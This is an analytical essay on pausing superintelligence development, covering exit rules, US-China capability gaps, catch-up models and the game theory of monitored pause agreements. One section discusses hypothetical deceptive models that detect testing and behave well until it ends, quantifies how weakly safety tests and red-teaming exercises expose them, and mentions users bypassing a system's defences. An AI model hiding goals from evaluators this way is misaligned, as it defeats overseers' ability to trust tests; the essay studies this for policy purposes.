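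An appointed body can be too strict or too lenient. Alexander argued that regulators usually prevent bad things but also block many good ones, citing the lack of new American nuclear plants. He also warned that they could approve a dangerous AI if it tricked them into thinking it was safe.

### Public consent

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The Statement does not specify how large a majority of scientists would count as a consensus, which countries' people would have to agree, or whether they would do so through polls, referendums or legislation.

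At about the same time, the institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the present, largely unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because people who want some regulation may still want their country to develop it first, and others may have no opinion. A government eager to restart development could overstate poll results just as much in the other direction.

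Belrose expected the end of a pause to become a culture-war issue almost unconnected to the state of safety research. Voters might keep a ban after the danger had passed, or lift it early because they had heard that AI would cure cancer. But as Haggstrom objected to Bostrom, no technical test can settle who has the right to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf. Requiring both public consent and evidence of safety therefore makes more sense than requiring consent alone.

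### Could anyone prove that AI is safe?

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary pause could become indefinite if developers had to prove that their systems were safe. They would have to rule out an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination, which many safety researchers fear. Without a breakthrough in understanding how models work internally, Barnett did not expect anyone to do this within six months, and doubted that anyone would within decades.

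The longer a pause lasted, the more reluctant people might be to release the overhang. Barnett also pointed to Germany, where a three-month halt to nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a plan to close every reactor. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

Barnett and Scher would reply that an indefinite halt is acceptable for as long as the danger remains. If developers cannot show that a technology is unlikely to kill everyone, a rule that keeps them waiting is working as intended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The halt would also not have to cover all AI, and Barnett and Scher expect governments to allow more kinds as people understand them better.

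Part of the disagreement is about the word "prove". According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, nobody can ever prove that a superintelligence is safe. People can only reduce the risk until it is low enough to accept, as they do with most other things. Under that standard, a pause could end while some doubt remained, which weakens Barnett's argument but does not defeat it. If no test can detect deception, the evidence might not meet even a fairly lenient standard.

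The policy writer Dean Ball said he would have kept silent if the Statement had called for never building superintelligence, but he did not see how research could proceed under a ban that lasted until someone proved the technology safe. Developers might need to build more capable models to gather the evidence, and the pause would forbid that. Miotti would let a single secure international institution do this research while everyone else stays under a compute cap. That makes a strict test easier to pass, but the institution would take some of the risks that the pause was meant to prevent.

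### A model that passes every test

Suppose a company wants to resume development with a model that has passed every available safety test. The tests could still have missed dangerous hidden goals, because a model with such goals might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

The larger the gap between the pass rates of honest and deceptive models, the more informative the test results are. As an illustration, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models like the one being tested are deceptive. If 95 percent of the honest models and 90 percent of the deceptive ones pass, then 855 honest models and 90 deceptive ones pass. About 9.5 percent of the passing models are deceptive, so the tests have hardly changed the original estimate of 10 percent. The result would be similar whenever deceptive models pass almost as often as honest ones.

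| Exit rule | Would development resume? |
|---|---|
| Calendar date | Yes, if the date has arrived, whatever the tests found |
| Fixed list of tests | Yes, because the model passed them all |
| Safety case | Only if the developer shows that even a deceptive model could not cause a catastrophe |
| "Justified confidence" | No, if people apply the standard honestly |
| MIRI's draft treaty | No, unless the United States and China both agree to loosen the limits |
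| Statement on Superintelligence | No, because scientists would probably not reach a broad consensus |
| Public consent alone | Possibly, since a perfect test record could persuade voters |

A fixed list of tests gives the most misleading result here, because the result seems to rest on evidence but that evidence has little to do with the danger that matters most. A safety case works better because reviewers would ask what the tests could have missed. The developer might still make its case by showing that its safeguards work against a deceptive model, without proving that the model is honest.

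### Measurements that would make a test usable

The most useful number in this example is the share of deceptive models that pass. If a better test let only 10 of the 100 through, about 1.2 percent of the passing models would be deceptive. To get that share below 0.1 percent, the test would have to catch more than 99 of the 100. Developers could estimate a test's detection rate by training some models to hide a known goal and seeing how many independent auditors can identify. The estimate might be too high, because deception that researchers plant may be easier to find than deception that arises by itself.

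Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, could provide evidence that does not depend on a model behaving well during a test. Finke suggests requiring that researchers first be able to explain the outputs of a model above a set capability level, using a complete set of understandable features (concepts inside the model). Researchers have not agreed on how to measure completeness. A stronger requirement would be a mathematical proof that a model meets certain safety rules, but many developers consider this unachievable.

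Testers can also measure how well a model resists people who try to make it produce harmful answers. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get past a system's defences. They often succeeded in some of the ten test cases, but nobody succeeded in all of them. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

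Even a perfect result, with no successful attacks in 3,000 hours, would have been compatible at 95 percent confidence with a true rate of one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who spent a million hours on the model after its release would succeed about a thousand times. An exit test would therefore need to specify how many hours of attack a model must withstand, how skilled the attackers must be, and how many successes are acceptable. Containment tests would need similar limits, including how many harmful actions the monitors may miss.

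A count of real incidents is easier to obtain but less informative. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them involving malicious actors. A decline in incidents during a pause would be weak evidence that restarting was safe, because it would reflect the models already in use, not the ones developers wanted to build next. Someone who opposed the restart could also cause incidents deliberately.

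Tests of existing models are limited evidence for ending a pause, because developers could then build more capable models that nobody has been able to test. Developers could partly address this by predicting how each new model will behave and letting independent testers check the predictions. Accurate predictions for several models in a row would give some reason to trust the next one. If the predictions had failed, even a perfect score on the current model would be a poor reason to restart.

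## How long can one country or company pause before rivals catch up?

A country that pauses alone has to meet its conditions for restarting before a rival overtakes it. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could halt for about a year before China caught up. The estimate depends mostly on how much of China's progress comes from copying American work. A company that pauses alone will usually have less time, because its closest rivals tend to be only a few months behind.

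### The gap between American and Chinese models

The best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability index, has found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months. The US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. American companies had also become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47.

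Until July, American leaders took comfort in estimates that the US led China by six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The gap looked much smaller that month, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

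Estimates of the gap also depend on the tests used. In the spring of 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, an average of four months behind the frontier. At about the same time CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

Private tests can show a wider gap, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. In October, Artificial Analysis moved 60 percent of its index to private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the top model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

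Kimi K3 was also much weaker at hacking than its July ranking suggested. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model, performed about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

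Bloomberg Intelligence reached a very different result, finding that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed the best American model by only 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But a percentage on one benchmark can't be converted into a lead in months, and the same DeepSeek model scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's new index, against the leader's 58.

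Nearly all of these figures compare models that companies have announced or released. Both American and Chinese companies keep some models to themselves, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

### Looking back and looking forward

A raw lead measures how old the leader's models were when the follower matched them. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (July 2026) used Epoch AI's index to estimate both times. The Chinese model Kimi K3 matched American models that were 4.4 to 5.3 months old. If their trend continued, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement in April 2026. The two fastest-improving Chinese companies would match it just under nine months after the announcement.

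Rivals would probably need more than the forecast 11 months to catch up with a leader that paused. The forecast assumes that Chinese models keep improving at their recent rate, which they reached while American companies were regularly releasing better models for them to learn from. If those releases stopped, Chinese progress would probably slow.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan derives the catch-up time from a model in which the follower improves in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its capability each month. Diffusion, or copying in the broad sense, closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the gap after t months is:

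(G + a/d) · exp(−d·t) − a/d

The gap reaches zero when exp(d·t) equals 1 + d·G/a, which gives a catch-up time of:

ln(1 + d·G/a) / d

The raw lead can be calculated from the same quantities. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was moving at a speed of a + d·G, so its raw lag was G / (a + d·G) months.

The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months. Take the middle of that range, six months, and measure capability in months of progress at the follower's old speed. G is then 6, and a + d·G is 1. The catch-up time comes out at 12 months only if a is about 0.203 and d about 0.133:

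ln(1 + 0.133 × 6 / 0.203) / 0.133 ≈ 12

At the time of the halt, about 80 percent (0.133 × 6) of the follower's monthly progress comes from copying and the other 20 percent from its own research.

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap, in months of progress | Follower's speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

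More than two-thirds of the gap disappears in the first six months, and the rest takes another six.

The next table applies the formula to other leads and other amounts of copying. It shows the catch-up time in months.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Raw lead of 4 months | Raw lead of 6 months | Raw lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
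| 80% | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| 90% | 10 | 15 | 23 |

Within the range of current measurements, then, the United States might have less than six months or well over a year.

### How much does China copy?

Gan calculated the 80 percent figure from the AI Futures Project's guess of 12 months, so it can't count as evidence for that guess. For the follower to catch up in 12 months, copying would have to supply 94 percent of its progress if the raw lead were four months, or 58 percent if the lead were eight months.

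Chinese developers probably copy a lot from American models, though nobody has measured how much it helps. The Korea Times reported that in September the FBI and two other US agencies accused them of aggressively extracting capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese companies deny that this kind of copying, called distillation, explains their progress. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the allegations. The results may be poor because American companies block many hacking requests, which would leave less to copy. But scaling01 points out that followers can improve quickly without distillation, because the leader has already shown which directions work.

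Comparing the two countries' compute suggests that the catch-up estimate of 12 months may be too long. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research is as productive as it would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened export controls, which would leave China with about 9 percent of the American total. Under Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute, Chinese research would then run at about 30 percent of the American speed at the same capability, rather than 13 percent, and the catch-up time would fall to about nine months. This is only a rough check because it ignores how each country divides its chips among companies and uses.

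### When a single company pauses

The leading American companies often change places. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI was almost six months behind the trend for the best models in September 2024 and more than a month ahead of it by December. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index overall, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on two of the nine tests.

A company's main rivals may also have about as much compute as it does, so they depend much less on copying. Gan calculates that a follower with the leader's compute and nothing to copy would take 4.4 months to catch up from six months behind. It would need less than six months because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. For a three-month lead, the same calculation gives about two and a half months.

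By that standard, a company that stopped all capability research for six months would probably restart behind at least one competitor.

### Buying more time

A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by making its work harder to copy or by slowing the follower's own research. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to a catch-up time of 12 months. The simple formula gives just over four extra months because it ignores growth in the follower's compute. In the full model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, adds 1.3 months, and cutting the speed of its research by a quarter adds 1.5 months.

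The extra time helps only if the leader uses it well. Gan estimates that a 12-month pause with safety research would leave a 29 percent risk of catastrophe worldwide, and that halving diffusion and extending the pause as far as the lead allows would lower the risk to 18 percent. Both figures depend on the scenario's high starting risk and exclude the cost of the controls.

Anthropic argued in May that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If China were 12 months behind and keeping pace without copying anything, an American pause would not slow it down, and it would catch up in about a year. So catching up might not take 24 to 48 months, twice the length of the lead.

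The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible in Gan's model, because controls on copying make a longer halt possible. The article's better point comes from a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a follower races while the leader pauses. The follower changes course when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, showing Chinese officials evidence of the danger could persuade China to stop, which export controls can't do.

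### Pressure to restart

The pressure would probably start well before the follower caught up. In the worked example, the gap falls from 6 months to 3.5 in the first three months of the halt. Officials who expected it to keep falling at that rate would think they had a little over four months left, when they had nine.

They would also struggle to measure the gap. The preliminary score that scaling01 calculated for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index had a 90 percent range of about four points. The frontier has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so that range covers roughly three and a half months of progress. Three months into the halt, the remaining gap would be no larger than that range.

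Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that better measurements might not help much. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Many arguments for racing concern China's engineers, data or electricity supply. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn this electricity into AI progress without more advanced chips. In July, after the release of Kimi K3, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The American lead was still several months by most measures.

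A government under this pressure could restart early. The AI Futures Project treats that option as a safeguard, since the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But if companies took two months to prepare their training runs, the government in the worked example would have to decide by month ten, when the remaining gap would be about two weeks of progress. Since nobody can measure a gap that small, a cautious government would decide much sooner.

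The leader could also keep the planned date but drop some stages of the restart. Under the model, dropping stages often seems unnecessary. To stay ahead, the leader only has to move faster than the follower's own research, which in the example means about 20 percent of the old speed. A slow restart late in the pause would therefore keep the lead, but it would leave almost no time to stop again if a test went badly. Stages that might require another halt would be the hardest to defend politically.

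Another response, suggested by the AI Futures Project, is that the government could relax its limit on risk if China accelerated. That may be right if a Chinese lead would be even more dangerous, but a rival's progress doesn't make the leader's own model safer. Anthropic warns that in a close race, companies are likely to feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments may avoid new rules for fear of falling behind.

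The leader could use the pause to seek a deal. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best while the American advantage is large. China might prefer to wait, because stopping while six months behind would keep it in second place. A leader that pauses first shows it is serious but loses bargaining power every month. Any deal would also have to address secret advances.

### What the companies' own rules allow

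Companies' safety frameworks set out which safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Several let the company do less if its rivals do less. Anthropic's loosened promise to pause may seldom apply, because it requires Anthropic to have a significant lead and the top companies are usually close together.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower exception, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Falling behind a rival would not be enough to justify an adjustment. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's measures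 might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

One company's use of these exceptions could lead another to use its own. If a company released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, that could meet OpenAI's condition for weakening OpenAI's safeguards. Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. That sounds stricter than the framework, but it doesn't define recklessness. Companies also revise their frameworks often, so one that is strict when a pause begins may be looser by the time the pause ends.

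### How a domestic limit can raise global risk

A country that limits its own developers also has to consider the danger from a rival that continues development. Gan compared several rules for a leader whose follower races at full speed and makes half as much safety progress each month as the leader. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

| The leader's policy | If the first to finish ends the danger | If the follower's takeoff also runs to the end |
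|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Limit on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The limit on monthly risk lowers the leader's risk from 75 percent to 65 percent if we ignore the follower, but it raises the global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent if the follower is racing.

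The limit slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to almost catch up. At the closest point, the follower would need only a month and a half to draw level if the leader halted. Two countries then have extremely capable AI, and the limit applies to only one of them. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. The leader contributes another 49, partly because slower progress at the end allows more months for something to go wrong.

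An early pause works better because the follower is still at a fairly safe level while the leader waits. The leader then uses its extra compute to finish quickly. Dividing compute into fixed shares spreads the delay over the whole takeoff, which also avoids a long wait at the most dangerous stage.

The middle column applies only if whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop it. Otherwise, every policy in the table leaves a risk of at least 86 percent. A unilateral pause would then lower the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because the follower would still go through its own dangerous takeoff. This suggests that a unilateral pause does much less good if the leader cannot influence what its rival does afterwards.

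### The case for slowing down anyway

The AI Futures Project favours a limit on risk that, unlike Gan's fixed one, would loosen if China sped up and tighten if China adopted similar rules. That could prevent the worst result in the table, as long as the government noticed the change in time. But it would also allow the most risk when the race was closest.

The AI Futures Project also argues that a domestic slowdown leaves China less to copy. Gan's model partly accounts for this but leaves out weak security. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they improved their security during a slowdown, they could have a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

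Amodei has argued, in a passage quoted by The Times of Israel, that if rival governments agreed on a speed limit, slowing from extremely fast progress to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". He is more cautious about slowing alone. In a passage quoted by Qian, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much slowing alone would reduce a leader's lead. In the worked example, a leader that permanently slowed to 80 percent of its old speed would keep a lead of about four and a half months of progress. It could later halt for about ten months before losing that lead, instead of twelve. At half speed, its lead would shrink to a little over two months of progress, and a later halt could last just under seven months. Even without an agreement, a mild slowdown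 would therefore leave most of the time the leader might want for a full pause later, but a large one would use up much of it.

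## Can a pause agreed between rivals last until its planned end?

If the United States and China both pause, the gap between them stays the same as long as both comply. They still have to fear a breakout, and Gan finds that this fear grows with time. In Gan's main example, a voluntary pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, even though neither side has cheated and the gap has not changed.

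Keeping the agreement greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe in Gan's scenario. The risk is 80 percent if the two countries race and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. It is almost as low, at 29 percent, if only the leader pauses, but a lone leader has to restart after 12 months, while two countries can keep pausing. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If the follower's takeoff runs to its end regardless, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

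### Why a later breakout succeeds sooner

Suppose the follower starts a secret programme on the first day of the pause. It needs 12 months to draw level with the halted leader, as it would if the leader had paused alone. If it waits a year before starting, it has the same gap to close, but it now has four times the compute, so its own research runs twice as fast. It draws level in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months. (The time does not halve each year because much of the follower's early progress comes from copying, which extra compute does not speed up in this model.)

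A detection standard that was good enough at the start of the pause can therefore fail later. If inspectors could reliably expose a breakout within ten months, the leader would be safe in the first weeks. If the breakout began a year later, the same inspectors would expose it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

### The four outcomes

Gan treats the agreement as a game in which each country either keeps the pause or secretly advances. A country's score for each outcome is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value of what it would then have, minus the burden of advancing or pausing. Survival is worth 1, and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other fails to respond in time. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent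 if both do. The burden is 0.8 for advancing and 0.2 for pausing.

If both pause, each country scores 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The same method gives the other scores:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country scores higher by advancing, whatever its rival does. Without monitoring, both would therefore advance and score 1.0 each, although each would score 2.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

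### What monitoring has to achieve, and what it may cost

Monitoring changes the result because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. The cheater then gets the race score of 1.0 instead of 3.2. If inspectors would expose a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they do so within w months is 1 − exp(−m·w). Here w is the response window, the time before the cheater's advantage becomes decisive. Cheating does not pay if:

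3.2 · exp(−m·w) + 1.0 · (1 − exp(−m·w)) ≤ 2.5

This requires m to be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, the minimum m is about 0.032, which means that inspectors would take 31 months on average to expose a breakout and would catch only about a third of breakouts in time. That is enough to deter a government that follows the scores, because it loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it and gains only 0.7 if they don't.

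Few governments would be comfortable with a system that missed two out of three breakouts. Monitoring would have to be six times as intensive to catch 90 percent of breakouts within 12 months. At the price Gan assumes, that monitoring would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to that country.

The pause is worth 1.5 to each country, the difference between pausing together (2.5) and racing (1.0). Monitoring at intensity m subtracts 27m from that value, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that maximum intensity, monitoring deters a breakout only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

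| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying for (1.5 or less)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Even before then, cooperation in the model is possible but not guaranteed, because both countries still advance if each expects the other to cheat.

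### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs one month to restart after an alarm | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
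| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect, but slow restarts also shorten the agreement by a surprising amount. If a government needed two months to restart its training runs, the agreement would be eight months shorter. This gives both sides a reason to keep their development teams ready during the pause, which also makes it easier for either to cheat.

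A pause between more evenly matched countries would not last as long. A rival with as much compute as the leader could catch up from six months behind in only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At the assumed price, an agreement could not begin. At half that price it could, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

If the two countries are equal in capability as well, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. How long the agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead Gan assumes is decisive. If a decisive lead takes progress equal to the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, the agreement can't hold at all.

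The main example may be too optimistic for the United States and China. It assumes the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed, but the estimate of Chinese compute that Anthropic cited implies about 30 percent. In Gan's closest case, the follower's research runs at 27 percent of the leader's speed, the catch-up time starts at 9.1 months, and the agreement can hold only until month 8.

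Matched safety research can have the opposite effect and make the agreement last longer. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader's safety progress, instead of making half as much, the risk after a 36-month pause falls from 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's risk when both countries pause, which falls from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. The score for keeping the agreement then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring worth more. The agreement lasts longer as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

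### How far to trust the dates

Nobody has measured the numbers that produce these dates. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the price assigned to monitoring is also only illustrative. The result that a breakout gets faster as compute grows is more reliable, because it does not depend on the scores.

The catastrophe risks in the game are also much lower than in the rest of Gan's scenario. With the scenario's own risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first do better to keep waiting than to join a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Six months of safety research would lower the risk of a race enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a risk of only 25 percent, the threat would be believable from the start, but cooperation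 would add so little benefit that the agreement would fail almost immediately.

Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the main scenario, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake the halted leader after a year. Even if the leader waited the full 36 months to restart, it would still finish the takeoff first, because it has far more compute. The breakout is therefore worthwhile only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack.

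### As the planned end approaches

A planned end date helps because a breakout has to succeed before the other country restarts. A secret programme started in month 31.8 of a 36-month pause would need all of the remaining 4.2 months to catch up. If the programme starts any later, the leader can restart on schedule while still ahead. In the main example, the dangerous period therefore lasts about 13 months, from month 18.9, when monitoring becomes too expensive, to month 31.8.

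Gan suggests an earlier scheduled restart as one remedy. In the example, a follower that starts in month 18.9 needs 6.9 months to catch up, so if the pause ended before month 25.8, no breakout that began after month 18.9 could succeed in time. A two-year pause could therefore last until its planned end, but a three-year pause could not. With the follower's research at 27 percent of the leader's speed, the longest pause that could last would be just under 15 months.

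An early end date removes the gain from overtaking a halted rival, but a country could still gain by restarting before that date. If two equal countries paused for three years at the start of the takeoff, each would need about 3.6 months after restarting to complete the takeoff, by Gan's catch-up formula. If one secretly restarted a month early, it would finish when the other was only about halfway through the capability gain. With no pause, the same head start would leave the other almost 90 percent of the way through. The longer the pause, the greater the advantage from restarting a few weeks early.

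Cheating would also be easiest to disguise in those last weeks, since both countries would be preparing data and training runs for the restart. If each expected the other to start a month early, each would have a reason to start two months early. Inspectors would need to be most alert at the end, and the agreement would have to define which preparations count as a start.

Gan's game covers only one review date at a time, so it does not capture this unravelling. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because a country that expects further agreements has more to lose by cheating. A pause that both sides can extend might therefore be more likely to last than one with a final end date, although Finke's warning about lobbying would apply to every renewal.

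### Why the AI Futures Project would not wait too long

The full pause in Plan A lasts five years, much longer than any agreement in Gan's example. Even so, its supporters want to finish with the agreement within a decade or two. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. The START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, lasted for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

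Two examples are too few to show how long an AI agreement would last. The nuclear treaties left each side with more than a thousand warheads, so a country would have gained little by hiding a few extra, whereas a secret lead in AI might be decisive.

Alexander's next reason is hidden compute. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could track new chips from the start. They could find most of the existing ones through sales records, and the largest data centres are too big to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. If a country secretly used the remaining 1.5 percent to develop the most dangerous AI it could, the project calculates that the country would need more than a decade to reach an explosive takeoff.

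Gan's assumptions give a similar answer. A full-speed programme uses half its compute for capability research. A hidden project with 1.5 percent of the compute, all used for that research, would run at about 17 percent of full speed at the same capability. If it got no more chips and copied nothing, it would need about 15 years to get through the takeoff.

This threat differs greatly from the breakout in Gan's agreement model, in which the follower uses its entire research programme and its compute keeps growing. A country could not run such a breakout on 1.5 percent of its chips. It would have to use data centres that inspectors already watch, where a standard of exposing a breakout within 31 months on average looks easy to meet. If chip tracking works, a cheater has to accept slower progress to make its programme harder to detect.

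The AI Futures Project is not certain about the 1.5 percent. It acknowledges in *Additional research for Plan A*, published in July 2026, that many of its members had different intuitions about secret projects. A commenter quotes the plan's estimate that a Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. This is an 80 percent interval, so the true figure could be higher. The AI Futures Project also considers secret work much more worrying if the pause begins once AI can automate AI engineering, because the hidden project would start with a very capable assistant.

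Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that fear of hidden projects is a poor reason to race. Anyone who thinks a tiny secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the leading companies, which have vastly more compute, to do it in a few months if nobody stops them. This is a good answer to people who want no restrictions at all, but it is less reassuring for a pause that lasts decades, during which only the hidden project would be advancing AI. Kokotajlo accepts this, which is one reason he prefers slow, open progress to a complete shutdown. He would reconsider if he became convinced that agreements could stay stable for decades.

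Training a model of a given capability also takes less compute each year, so the same amount of hidden compute becomes more dangerous. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous model tenfold, the hidden 1.5 percent could do what once took 15 percent. Alexander expects that university-scale hardware might eventually be enough to train one, and then no inspection could rule out a secret project. Governments could slow this trend, but stopping it might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth.

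Ordinary phones and computers are still far from replacing data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which is more than any government could recruit in secret.

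### Mutual destruction of compute

The AI Futures Project wants each country to be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal, so that the overhang would not speed up a race if Plan A broke down. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the aim is to return both sides roughly to where they started.

Kokotajlo describes two ways for each country to stop its rival from using new chips, and would use both. The chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country regularly sent a code. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China built its own in Canada. Either country could then seize or destroy the other's chips without attacking its home territory, which he hopes would make a world war less likely.

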